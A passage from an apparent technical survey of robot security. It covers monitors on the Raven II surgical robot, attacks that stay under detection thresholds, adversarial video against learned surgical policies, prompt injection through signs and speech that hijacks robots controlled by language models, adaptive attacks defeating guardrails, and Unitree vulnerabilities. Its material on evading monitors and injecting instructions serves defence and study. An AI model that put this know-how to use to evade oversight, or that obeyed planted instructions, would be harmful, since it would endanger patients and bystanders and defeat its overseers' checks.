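Alemzadeh and colleagues built a detector of this second type. They designed it to predict jumps of more than 1 millimetre within one or two milliseconds, which surgeons had told them would be unsafe. It modelled the motors and the first three of each arm's seven joints, which most affect the position of the instrument's tip. One prediction took 11 microseconds, so the detector could easily run in every control cycle.

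The researchers ran the model 600 times without an attack and set the thresholds so that normal movement exceeded them only 0.1% to 0.2% of the time. To reduce false alarms further, the detector raised an alert only if motor acceleration, motor speed and joint speed were all abnormal.

They tested it on two attacks. In one, the malware changed the surgeon's inputs after the control software had received them. In the other, it changed the motor commands after the safety checks. The tests comprised 1,925 simulated runs of the first attack and 1,361 of the second, and the researchers repeated representative cases on the real robot. They compared the detector with the Raven II's existing safety checks:

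| What the malware changed | Detector | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms in other runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's inputs | New model | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| Surgeon's inputs | Existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| Motor commands | New model | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |
| Motor commands | Existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |

The detection rates show the new detector's advantage over the existing checks better than its average accuracy of 90%, which is only slightly higher than theirs. The detector missed almost none of the unsafe motor commands, while the existing checks missed about a fifth. It also usually predicted the arm's jump before it happened, while the existing checks often reacted only after the arm had moved. On the real robot, some of these jumps were violent enough to break the arm's cables.

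The detector's main weakness is false alarms. The published rates imply that about a third of the test runs with altered motor commands were unsafe, and that about 80% of the detector's alarms in that test were correct. Attacks on real operations would be far rarer. If only one run in 1,000 were unsafe and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

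The tests also showed that the robot's ordinary control loop gives some protection. It corrected small errors in the motor commands, which affected the arm only if the malware kept adding them for more than 64 milliseconds. An attacker therefore has to make a large change, which the model can predict, or keep up a small one.

The detector must be somewhere the malware cannot reach. Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend putting it as close to the motors as possible, but the last processor before the Raven II's motors is an 8-bit chip with 128 kilobytes of program memory, which is probably too weak for the calculations. They suggest using separate, trusted hardware. Werth and Morris (2023), in *A digital twin internal to a PLC to detect malicious commands*, put a model of the plant inside the industrial controller. The model can detect dangerous commands that reach the controller from elsewhere,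 but an attacker with full control of the controller, as Stuxnet's designers had, could switch the model off.

### How small a change a monitor can notice

In September 2026, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, a different team from the one that studied packet loss, asked how far an attacker could move the tip of the instrument without a monitor noticing. They took 1 millimetre as the largest error that surgery can tolerate. They considered three places where an attacker might change the data:

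- the target position, after the control software has received the surgeon's command;
- the motor torque (turning force), after the safety checks;
- the joint position that the robot reports back.

They also considered three ways the error could vary over time. A step adds the whole error at once, a ramp adds it gradually, and noise adds a different random error to each reading.

The researchers added false data to public recordings of a Raven II working normally, rather than attacking a real robot. For the reported positions, they only had to edit the recorded values. For the other two places, they had to simulate how the arm would have responded, so those results depend on their model of the motors. To check that the detector was not simply recognising edited files, they repeated the procedure with an error of zero, and the detector did no better than chance.

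Their main detector was a small neural network that examined 227 milliseconds of data at a time and gave each of these windows a score. They defined the detection floor as the smallest error at which a window with false data would score higher than a clean window 90% of the time. The floors, measured at the tip of the instrument, were:

| Pattern | Network watches reported positions | Network watches commands |
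|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.14 mm | 0.29 mm |
| Ramp | 1.30 mm | None found |
| Noise | 0.03 mm | None found |

A sudden step in the reported position was detectable at about a seventh of the tolerance, but an error spread across a window could exceed the tolerance and still go undetected. The network detected no ramp in the commands at any size tested, because a slow drift looks like a surgeon adjusting their posture. Random noise looks like normal hand tremor.

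An attacker can also spread an error over many windows. If a false reading drifts by 0.1 degrees a second, it adds about 0.17 millimetres per window, far below the smallest ramp the monitor can detect, but the total error passes 1 millimetre in about 1.3 seconds. The monitor cannot simply be made more sensitive to drift, because stretching in the robot's own cables also causes it. Over six hours with a 500-gram load and no attack, the reported position of one joint drifted 0.8 degrees from the true position.

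Zhang and colleagues therefore added an hourly test that used an external sensor and the readings of two other motors connected by the same cable. If the error in one joint grew but the cable did not seem to have stretched, something other than the cable was responsible. The test detected a difference of 0.65 millimetres, but running it once an hour is far too infrequent to prevent an injury during an operation. An attacker who changed both sets of readings consistently could also evade it.

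The researchers compared two simpler tests as well. One measured the tracking error, the difference between where the controller wanted a joint to be and where the joint reported that it was. The other checked whether the reported motion fitted the torque:

| What the attacker changes | Floor for tracking error | Floor for torque against motion |
|---|---|---|
| Target position | 2.85 mm | None |
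| Motor torque | 0.53 mm | Probably none |
| Reported position | 1.35 mm | 0.81 mm |

A false target position is hard to detect because the robot carries out the command correctly. The motors follow the false target, the sensors measure the movement accurately, and the tracking error soon disappears. A more precise robot follows the false target more closely, which makes the attack harder to detect.

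### False alarms in an hour of surgery

The detection floors make the monitor look more practical than it is, because they come from comparing a clean window with an altered one. A monitor in an operating theatre has to judge each window alone and decide whether to raise an alarm. When Zhang and colleagues set a fixed limit on false alarms, the network had no detection floor for any of the three patterns in the reported positions, because a few clean windows scored so highly that the threshold had to be above almost all the scores.

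The limit has to be strict because the monitor makes about 15,850 decisions an hour. If it were wrong about only 0.1% of clean windows, it would raise

15,850 × 0.001 ≈ 16

false alarms an hour, or one about every four minutes. Staff would soon switch it off. To raise only one false alarm in ten hours, it could be wrong about no more than one clean window in 158,500. Even confirming that a monitor met this standard would take about 30 hours of clean recordings without a single alarm, if the windows were independent.

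Requiring two alarms in a row would help if false alarms occurred independently, but an unusual movement by the surgeon often lasts more than one window and could trigger both. Waiting for the second alarm would also delay the response by another fifth of a second. It may be better to match the response to the strength of the evidence. After a weak alarm, the system could slow the arm slightly or ask the surgeon to confirm a movement, and it would stop the arm only after a strong alarm.

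A surgeon who watches the arm can notice some attacks that the monitor misses, if the video is genuine. An autonomous robot lacks this protection. If it receives a false joint position, its controller will move the joint to correct an error that does not exist.

### Attacks that no monitor can detect

A better model reduces the residual in normal operation, but some attacks produce no residual at all. Pasqualetti and colleagues define an attack as undetectable if the sensors read exactly what they would read in some normal operation. Let y(x, u, t) be the reading at time t when the machine starts in state x and the attacker adds the signal u. The attack is undetectable if there are two starting states x₁ and x₂ for which

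y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

The right-hand side contains no attack. The readings are identical in both cases, so no program that receives only the readings can distinguish the two.

For example, an attacker could drain a water tank by 1 centimetre a minute through a hidden outlet and add 1 centimetre a minute to the level sensor's reading. The reading would then be the same as if the outlet were closed. Pasqualetti and colleagues designed a similar attack on a simulated city water network, in which the attacker steals water from a reservoir.

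The operator could test the system by briefly pumping in more water. This would expose an attacker who was replaying a recording, as in the earlier version of Stuxnet, because the recording would not show the extra water. But it would not expose the attacker at the tank, because if the pump adds 2 centimetres, the true level and the false reading both rise by 2 centimetres. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that in linear systems, test signals do not make an undetectable attack detectable, even if the attacker doesn't know what the signals are.

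Their attacker is unrealistically powerful, with complete knowledge of the machine and its state at every moment. Errors in a real attacker's model will leave a residual, but the attacker only needs to keep it below the threshold, not at zero. In the tank, the best defense is to fit the outlet with a flow meter that the attacker cannot reach. Each independent sensor gives the attacker another reading to falsify.

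### How many sensors the attacker can corrupt

With enough independent sensors, a controller can work out the true state even when some readings are false. Fawzi and colleagues determined how many corrupted sensors a linear system can tolerate. The controller can recover the true state with q corrupted sensors if, for every pair of different states the machine might be in, more than 2q sensors would at some point read differently in one state than in the other.

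Suppose only four of a machine's sensors can distinguish state 1 from state 2, and the attacker controls two of them. The machine is in state 1. The two honest sensors give the readings for state 1, and the attacker makes the other two give the readings for state 2. The controller would receive the same four readings if the machine were in state 2 and the attacker controlled the other pair, so it cannot tell which pair to trust. With a fifth sensor, the three honest readings would outnumber the two false ones, and the controller could identify the state.

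A system can therefore tolerate an attack only if the attacker controls fewer than half the sensors. With p sensors, it can tolerate at most p/2 − 1 (rounded up) corrupted sensors, which is one out of three or four and two out of five. Almost all linear systems reach this maximum. The sensors do not have to measure the same thing, because the model relates their readings over time. For example, a speed sensor can help check a position sensor.

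The basic result assumes an exact model, no noise and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes later methods that allow for noise and timing errors. It is still common to assume that the set of attacked sensors is fixed, as *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) does. This assumption is plausible over a few seconds, since breaking into another sensor usually takes longer.

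The greater difficulty in practice is that sensors often share a computer. Fawzi and colleagues count a sensor as attacked if the attacker can change its reading anywhere on the way to the controller. On the Raven II, every encoder reading passes through the control PC, so malware there can corrupt them all. At Natanz, one controller handled the pressure sensors of up to six cascades. Adding more sensors to either system would help only if some of them reported to another computer.

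State estimation also cannot by itself ensure that the motors carry out the controller's commands, as the 2023 survey notes. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) works out when a controller can still recover the state if the attacker has corrupted some of the motors or valves as well as sensors. But even if the controller can detect that its motors are not following commands, it still needs some other way to stop them.

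### Defences that do not depend on detecting the attack

Engineers can limit what a compromised machine is able to do, whether or not anyone notices the attack. Each of these defences relies on some part that the attacker must not control:

| Defence | What it prevents | What the attacker must not control |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Unapproved software starting | The signing key and the first code the processor runs |
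| Separate safety controller | Movement beyond set limits | The safety controller, its sensors and its connection to the brakes |
| Simplex architecture | States from which the machine cannot recover | The simple controller, the switch and their sensors |
| Hardware limits | Too much force, speed or travel | The physical parts and any settings they depend on |

With secure boot, the processor starts from a small program that nobody can rewrite. This program checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, that software checks the next, and so on. Neupane and colleagues blame the 2015 Jeep hack on the lack of this kind of check. The chain of checks has to include every program and library that can affect the motors. The malware on the Raven II could reload itself each time the robot's software started, and a check that stopped at the operating system's kernel would have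 missed it.

Secure boot does not detect an attacker who exploits a flaw in approved software after it has started, although restarting the machine should remove malware that exists only in memory. Secure boot also fails if the attacker can sign software. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Stuxnet's designers used digital certificates stolen from two companies, so Windows accepted some of their malicious software as genuine.

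A separate safety controller can apply the brakes even if the main computer is compromised, but many still rely on signals that a compromised computer can send. The Raven II's safety controller applies the brakes if it stops receiving a regular "I'm alive" signal from the control software. This stops the robot if the software crashes or detects an unsafe command, but not if malware changes the commands after the software has checked them, because the software keeps sending the signal. The foot pedal that releases the brakes has a similar weakness. Its position reaches the robot as data from the console, so a compromised console can falsely report that the surgeon's foot is down.

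A better safety controller would measure the arm's position and speed with its own sensors and cut the motors' power directly. It should also have no network connection through which someone could reprogram it. Stuxnet's designers reprogrammed the controllers of the protection system at Natanz, even though it was separate from the system that controlled the rotors' speed.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, lets a machine use a complex controller that nobody fully trusts. A second controller only keeps the machine safe and is simple enough to verify. A small program monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller just before it would be too late for that controller to prevent a failure. The switch does not depend on whether the cause is an attack, a bug or a bad decision. The verified geofence on the Little Bird helicopter worked on a similar principle.

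For an arm that approaches a barrier, the switching rule is a short calculation. Let d be the distance to the barrier, v the arm's speed, a the greatest acceleration the complex controller can command, b the braking rate and T the time between checks. The complex controller may keep control for another period only if

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) < d.

The first two terms are the furthest the arm can travel before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance after that. At 0.5 metres a second, with a and b both 2 metres per second squared and a check every 10 milliseconds, the left side is about 73 millimetres, so the simple controller must take over if the barrier is closer than that. The rule fails if the distance sensor is faulty or if malware can send commands to the motors without going through the switch. The switch and the simple controller therefore need their own hardware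 if the attacker may control the main computer.

Hardware limits depend least on trusting the software, because a weaker motor, a clutch that slips under too much force or a solid stop at the end of a joint's range works the same way whatever the software commands. Limiting an arm's speed to 0.25 metres a second instead of 2 cuts its maximum kinetic energy by a factor of 64. A limit stored as a setting is weaker, because malware may change it. The motors at Natanz could run at up to 100,000 revolutions per minute, and their programmable power supplies accepted any speed command from the controller. A fixed limit just above the normal speed of 63,000 would have prevented the overspeed attack, but not the attack that slowed the rotors down.

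Limits like these can make a warehouse robot fairly safe even when an attacker controls all its software, because the robot rarely needs to move fast near people. They protect a surgical patient less, because an instrument limited to 50 millimetres a second can still travel 10 millimetres in the fifth of a second it takes a surgeon to react. A surgical robot must also be able to cut tissue, so no limit on force can prevent every harmful cut. A safety controller could keep the instrument out of a region the surgeon marked before the operation, but elsewhere it could not distinguish the cuts the surgeon intended from those the attacker made.

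## Attacks through what the robot sees and is told

Some robots move without a person directing each movement, using a learned policy, a controller trained from data that turns camera images and sometimes spoken or written instructions into actions. An attacker can misdirect such a robot without touching its control channel, software or keys, by changing what the camera sees, what the sensors measure or what somebody tells the robot. The robot's own controller then issues the harmful commands and the arm carries them out accurately, so neither an authentication check nor a monitor that compares motion with commands will catch the attack.

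In sensor spoofing, an attacker gives a sensor a false physical signal. An adversarial image contains changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make a trained program respond wrongly. In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in text or speech that a language model should treat only as information, and the model follows the instruction.

### False signals to the sensors

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots controlled by AI. Counterfeit satellite signals can lead a drone far off its route. Attackers can make a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detect obstacles that don't exist or miss real ones. Sound can make some gyroscopes register rotation that isn't happening, or disturb a camera's stabiliser and blur the picture. Laser light can add coloured stripes to a picture and interfere with the recognition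 of traffic lights.

A robot with several kinds of sensor is harder to deceive. A drone can compare its satellite position with an estimate from its accelerometers. But an accelerometer that is wrong by only 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 18 metres after a minute. The drone has to tolerate disagreements of that size, and a patient attacker can keep the false position within that margin. Extra copies of one sensor help less than different sensors, because the same sound may disturb every gyroscope of the same model.

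Some signals can carry authentication. Europe's Galileo satellites now authenticate their navigation messages, which stops an attacker from forging them. An attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them slightly late, and each microsecond of delay makes a satellite seem 300 metres further away.

### Small changes to a picture

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a policy 150,528 numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy multiplies each number by a weight of size w and adds up the results, and that the attacker may change each number by at most ε. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of every change so that they all push the output the same way. With n numbers, the output then moves by

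nεw.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move it by only

√n εw.

The chosen changes therefore have √n, or about 388, times as much effect. Real policies are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave roughly like one when the changes are small. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy made an argument of this kind in 2015. It explains why a policy can cope with a noisy camera but fail when somebody deliberately alters the picture.

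Attackers can also put the misleading pattern in the scene itself. Ma and colleagues cite stickers that disrupt several policies and objects with slightly altered shapes that robots fail to grasp. Some altered images make a robot do nothing, which is dangerous if someone depends on its help. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can make a policy misbehave only when a particular object comes into view.

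### The June 2026 study of surgical policies

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested altered video on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. Surgeons do not yet use learned policies of this kind on patients, so the robot worked on soft models of tissue. In one task it removed a piece of foam representing dead tissue, and in the other it pushed a needle through an artificial wound. The researchers trained three widely used types of policy (ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0) on 80 demonstrations of the first task and 100 of the second.

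Jin and colleagues assumed an attacker who could alter the video on its way across the network but could not send commands, change the controller or falsify the joint readings. The attacker also had the policy's weights and, depending on the attack, its training data or the live picture. The researchers justify this generous assumption by noting that developers increasingly publish their policies.

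They tried a fixed change that the attacker prepares beforehand, a new change calculated for every frame, and a change that resembles a shift in lighting. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials when the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task:

| Video | Foam: ACT | Foam: Diffusion Policy | Foam: π0 | Needle: ACT | Needle: Diffusion Policy | Needle: π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
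| Unaltered | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Random noise | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Fixed change | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| New change for each frame | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighting-like change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a second set of 180 trials, the attacker tried to steer one joint in a chosen direction. The robot completed the task in 23 of them, compared with 17 of 180 for the disruptive attacks. Jin and colleagues report an average fall in success of 61%, by which they mean percentage points, from about 72% to 11%. This is a relative fall of about 85%.

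The researchers measured the size of the changes with a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. The fixed and frame-by-frame changes scored 0.90 to 0.97, close to the 0.94 to 0.97 for harmless random noise. The lighting-like changes were larger, with scores from 0.68 to 0.95, but looked more natural.

The attackers had much less control over where the arm went. Steering shifted the chosen joint by at most 4.6% of its normal movement per step, and by less than 1% in the needle task. Some attempts moved the joint the wrong way. Small shifts can add up, but the study gives stronger evidence that an attacker can ruin a task than that they can guide a needle to a chosen spot. Ruining the task could still injure a patient, since some grippers suddenly overshot and some needles snapped.

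A supervising surgeon might not react in time. Nine students watched recordings of the foam task and pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. They took 1.8 to 6.3 seconds on average, depending on the attack, and the instrument strayed 12 to 43 millimetres from its proper path. The students were not surgeons, but unlike a surgeon in an ordinary operation, they knew to look for strange behaviour. They noticed the frame-by-frame attack soonest because its calculations visibly slowed the video. This attack needed three to five seconds per frame against the two slower policies, so it is not yet practical against them during live surgery. The lighting-like attack needed less than 20 milliseconds.

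Jin and colleagues tried two defences on the ACT policy in the foam task. Compressing each picture as a JPEG, which removes some fine detail, raised successes from 6 to 8 against the fixed change and from 0 to 3 against the frame-by-frame change. It made no difference against the lighting-like change. Training the policy on attacked pictures was worse, because successes without an attack fell from 9 to 3. Under the three attacks, the retrained policy succeeded 3, 2 and 0 times.

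Keeping the weights secret would give some protection. A fixed change calculated for ACT worked poorly against π0, and attacks prepared for one task had little effect on the other. However, the disruptive lighting-like attack carried over from ACT to π0, so an attacker with similar training data might be able to develop an attack on their own policy.

### Instructions in the robot's surroundings

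Many newer robots use a language model that also interprets pictures and can therefore read signs. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether signs could misdirect drones and vehicles that use these models. The attacker knows the task and the model's standing instructions and can practise on the same model, but does not know its weights and never touches the vehicle or its computers. In simulation, the signs succeeded up to 95.5% of the time against a system that tracks objects from a drone, 81.8% against a driving system and 72.8% against one that chooses emergency landing sites. On a real robotic vehicle, the success rate reached at least 87%.

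A simple sign often fails. One driving model stopped for pedestrians despite a sign with an instruction to proceed, but obeyed a different version of the sign with the same word on it. The high success rates therefore depend on testing signs beforehand, which is easy if the robot uses a model that anyone can buy access to. The attacker can then put the text in many places, such as on a poster or another object (UC Santa Cruz, *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots*, 2026).

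At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the BT6 team demonstrated similar attacks on Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot, which was controlled in the tests by Google's Gemini Robotics models. According to Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, the team used only the robot's camera and microphone. Nearby speech could make the robot more aggressive, and its behaviour changed markedly after it read a printed code with an instruction to run up to a person and jump. BT6 also described failures in which a planted instruction makes the robot ignore or reinterpret what its operator says later. Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that these attacks are possible but not how reliable they are.

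A planted sentence can also be the first step in an ordinary computer break-in. In a talk listed by CCC, a German hacker association, researchers describe how one spoken or typed sentence to a Unitree humanoid's language model led to administrator rights on the robot's computer. The manufacturer could have prevented this with ordinary limits on the model's permissions, because a model that talks to people does not need administrator rights.

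### Which attacks authenticated video would stop

Jin and colleagues' attacks all relied on altering video frames between the camera and the policy. If the camera added an authentication tag to each frame, the policy's computer could reject altered frames, though the researchers did not test this defense. The robot would also need a safe response to the missing video. Alternatively, a designer could run the policy on a computer beside the patient, so that its video never crosses an outside network.

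As with the altered speed-limit sign that misled Tesla cars, authentication does not help when the camera accurately records a misleading scene:

| Attack | Would authenticated video stop it? |
|---|---|
| Altering video on the network | Yes, but the altered frames are lost |
| Electrical interference with the camera's cable | Only if the camera adds the tag before the cable |
| A misleading sign, sticker or object | No |
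| Laser light or sound aimed at the camera | No |
| False signals to other sensors | No |
| Spoken instructions | No |
| Tampering with the training data | No |

For the lighting-like attack, Jin and colleagues changed the video digitally and adjusted it for each frame. An attacker could take over a networked lightbulb above the operating table, but these results do not establish that a real lamp could produce the same effect. The attack therefore may not belong with the misleading scenes.

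### When an acceptable command is dangerous

Protecting the language model and protecting the machine are both necessary, but Ma and colleagues argue that doing each separately is not enough. One reason is that the same action can have different results in different physical states. If s(t) is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, and a(t) is the action, then

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).

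A check that looks only at the action cannot determine whether the next state will be safe.

Suppose a robot grips a 0.3-kilogram glass from both sides with a force of 5 newtons. If the coefficient of friction is 0.4, friction can support 2 × 0.4 × 5 = 4 newtons, so the robot can accelerate the glass upwards at up to 4/0.3 − 9.8, or about 3.5 metres per second squared. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.3, the limit is about 0.2. A robot told to lift the glass at 2 metres per second squared will therefore hold the dry glass but drop the wet one, even though the wording and intention of the command are the same.

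Safety checks on the machine can miss dangers in the task itself. A collision-avoidance system can keep a robot from touching anything while it carries a bottle of cleaning fluid to a toddler. Ma and colleagues point out that information gets lost as the language model passes a goal to the planner, which then passes a path to the motors. The motor controller may never receive the information that the cup the robot is carrying is hot. Plans also go out of date. If a language model takes two seconds to choose an action, someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 3 metres in that time.

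Ma and colleagues conclude that checking an action once, before the robot carries it out, is fundamentally insufficient. That is true of checking a command's wording. But a check that runs throughout the movement can use the current state, as the stopping-distance rule for an arm near a barrier does. Engineers can also set a limit for the worst state they expect, though the robot would then have to lift every glass as if it were wet.

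### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

Developers have tried to make language models ignore planted instructions (prompt injection) by training them, marking untrusted text, or repeating the user's request after it. Many of these defences did well against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's safety rules. They used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps changing the attack until it succeeds. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

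Testing a defence against a fixed list of known attacks can be misleading. Known attacks succeeded against two prompt injection defences as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for new attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

These tests used text, not robots, and deliberately gave the attackers a lot of computing power. Someone holding up a sign in the street may get only one or two attempts before people notice, but they can practise first on another robot of the same model, which makes that limit less of an obstacle. Nasr and colleagues add that researchers have regularly broken published defences against adversarial images as well. Some methods can prove that no change below a certain size will alter a program's answer, but the guarantee usually covers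 only very small changes.

The NCSC is also pessimistic. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post on the agency's website, technical director David C explains that developers can fully prevent SQL injection because a database can keep instructions separate from data. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Prompt injection therefore "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. David C advises developers to distrust claims that a product can stop it.

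Planted instructions are a stronger reason to think some attacks can't be prevented than the general argument that attack techniques keep changing. Engineers know how to eliminate most memory errors and forged commands, but nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore every planted instruction. For now, manufacturers can't prevent a determined attacker from sometimes influencing such a model's decisions, though they may be able to keep those decisions from causing harm.

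### Limiting what the robot may do

David C recommends that ordinary software, rather than a language model, should restrict what the system can do. One simple rule is that a model processing information from someone should have only that person's permissions. Anyone can put up a sign, so a delivery robot that reads one should have no more authority than a passer-by. The robot might wait or take another route in response to the sign, but it should not be able to run at someone or turn off its obstacle avoidance. An attacker could still use a sign to delay the robot if it is allowed to wait.

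According to Antipov, the Go2's software contained a function for attacking people and a command to turn off obstacle avoidance. The manufacturer could remove the function and let only authenticated operators use the command. Hardware limits and an independent safety controller would add protection that does not depend on the model.

Fixed permissions work less well when the danger depends on the situation. Standing in a doorway is usually harmless, but not when people need to escape from a fire. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, therefore designed RoboGuard, which works out the limits from the robot's surroundings:

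1. The designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone.
2. The robot builds a map of nearby places and objects.
3. A separate language model, which never receives the user's instructions, applies the rules to the map and writes precise constraints.
4. An ordinary program checks the robot's plan against the constraints, and replaces the plan if it breaks any of them.

The constraints are formulas about sequences of actions. For example, G ¬goto(exit) means that at every step, the robot does not go to the exit. If φ₁ to φₙ are the constraints, a plan has to satisfy

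φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ,

where ∧ means "and". Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the last step always enforces the constraints. The proof does not cover whether the language model wrote the right ones. It sometimes failed to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon, for instance.

The researchers tested RoboGuard with 70 harmful prompts in three simulated environments, including against adaptive attackers with different amounts of information:

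| Attacker | Harmful plans that got through |
|---|---|
| Not adaptive, without RoboGuard | 92.3% |
| Not adaptive, with RoboGuard | 2.3% |
| Adaptive, sees inputs and outputs | 2.5% |
| Adaptive, also sees the map | 2.9% |
| Adaptive, also sees the constraints | 3.8% |
| Adaptive, sees the map and the constraints | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not block any of the ten safe tasks. The paper's summary gives a rate below 3%, which does not hold for the two best-informed attackers. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful prompts, but those attacks were not adaptive. Even if the trials were independent, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

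The adaptive attacks were also quite weak. Each used only 15 queries to a language model, far less effort than Nasr and colleagues put into theirs. All the attacks came through the user's instructions, which RoboGuard's separate model never receives. That model does receive the map, so a false sensor reading or a misleading sign could affect the constraints. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would make the guardrail fail.

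*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues) tested RoboGuard again in October 2026, alongside the guardrail SafePlan and the paper's own system, RuleGraph. RuleGraph divides an instruction into parts and rejects the harmful ones. It then makes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule and combines these into one plan that satisfies all the rules. A language model judges the plans without seeing the planner's reasons, so a persuasive excuse cannot influence it.

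Besides 70 purely harmful prompts, the researchers used 97 longer instructions, most of which combined harmless tasks with a dangerous one. A robot handled a mixed instruction correctly if it did all the harmless parts and left out the dangerous one:

| Guardrail | Harmful prompts carried out | Same, adaptive attacker | Longer instructions: harm carried out | Longer instructions: handled correctly |
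|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.5% |

The failures came from misjudging what is dangerous. In one case, RoboGuard's language model wrote a constraint that forbade the robot from turning an oven off, although the danger was leaving it on with the door open. In another, both older guardrails allowed the robot to unplug a carbon monoxide detector, which disables it. RoboGuard's constraints forbade only switching the detector off, and SafePlan accepted the request as a routine audit.

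RuleGraph's perfect score is encouraging, but it comes from the system's own developers, and the reported attack success rates for most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also been near zero. Zero failures in 70 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. RuleGraph also relies on language models for all its safety judgements, so it lacks the fixed final check that RoboGuard has. Taheri and colleagues do not claim that it stops every attack, and they tested only written instructions.

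Neither guardrail would help with the surgical policies, which produce joint movements rather than plans in words. A controller can limit those movements directly. Taheri and colleagues cite a system that corrects a learned policy when a collision is imminent, using a rule called a control barrier function. If h is the distance to a forbidden region, the rule requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. With α = 2 per second, the instrument may approach at up to 40 millimetres a second from 20 millimetres away, but at only 10 millimetres a second from 5 millimetres away. In theory it slows down enough never to reach the boundary.

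Altered video cannot affect this limit if the controller takes the instrument's position from the joint sensors and staff marked the permitted region before the operation. But tissue moves during surgery, and a badly placed stitch may be well inside that region. David C advises against using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The same advice is sensible for a learned policy that sutures a patient, at least until the policy can work safely from altered video or the surgeon can reliably stop it in time.

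## Whether available defences are used in practice

Engineers have known for years how to make a robot check who is commanding it, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers repeatedly found robots on sale that accepted commands from unauthorised people. In most of the published cases, researchers broke into robots they had bought or borrowed to demonstrate the problem, then warned the manufacturer. Saboteurs also attacked dams and power plants in the same period, getting in through equally basic security gaps.

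### Unitree's robots

Unitree is a Chinese company that sells robots at unusually low prices. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack on the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, UniPwn gave an attacker complete control of the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids, and an infected robot could automatically attack others within Bluetooth range.

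Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) describes the checks missing from a Unitree robot. The encryption keys were fixed in the software, so anyone who extracted them could send valid commands. The robot also accepted an easily guessed word as proof of identity and passed unchecked user text to its operating system. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that the same flaws affected many models because the models share firmware, the software built into the machine.

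Makris and Finisterre had been trying to warn Unitree since May through LinkedIn, GitHub and many email addresses, but the flaws were still unpatched on 20 September, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*. In *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, Posch (2026) writes that the video maker Benn Jordan could still run commands on a Unitree robot dog through the Wi-Fi password field when he tested it in May 2026. This seems very similar to the unchecked text in UniPwn, though the robot may have had old firmware.

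The company had become easier to reach by then. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) recounts how he and a colleague bought a Go2 in October 2025 and found a serious flaw within two days. The robot's programs exchanged messages over DDS without authentication, so another machine on the network could send the robot a program to run with full administrator rights. A newer firmware version had hidden the relevant messages, but the pair found another route the same day they learned this, through programs stored in the robot's phone app. The robot ran these without checking whether anyone had altered them.

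Unitree replied to their first email within a day and opened an official channel for such reports in November. It released a fix on 24 February 2026, nearly four months after the report. Laflamme expects the message flaw to remain in the EDU edition, which Unitree sells to developers and universities.

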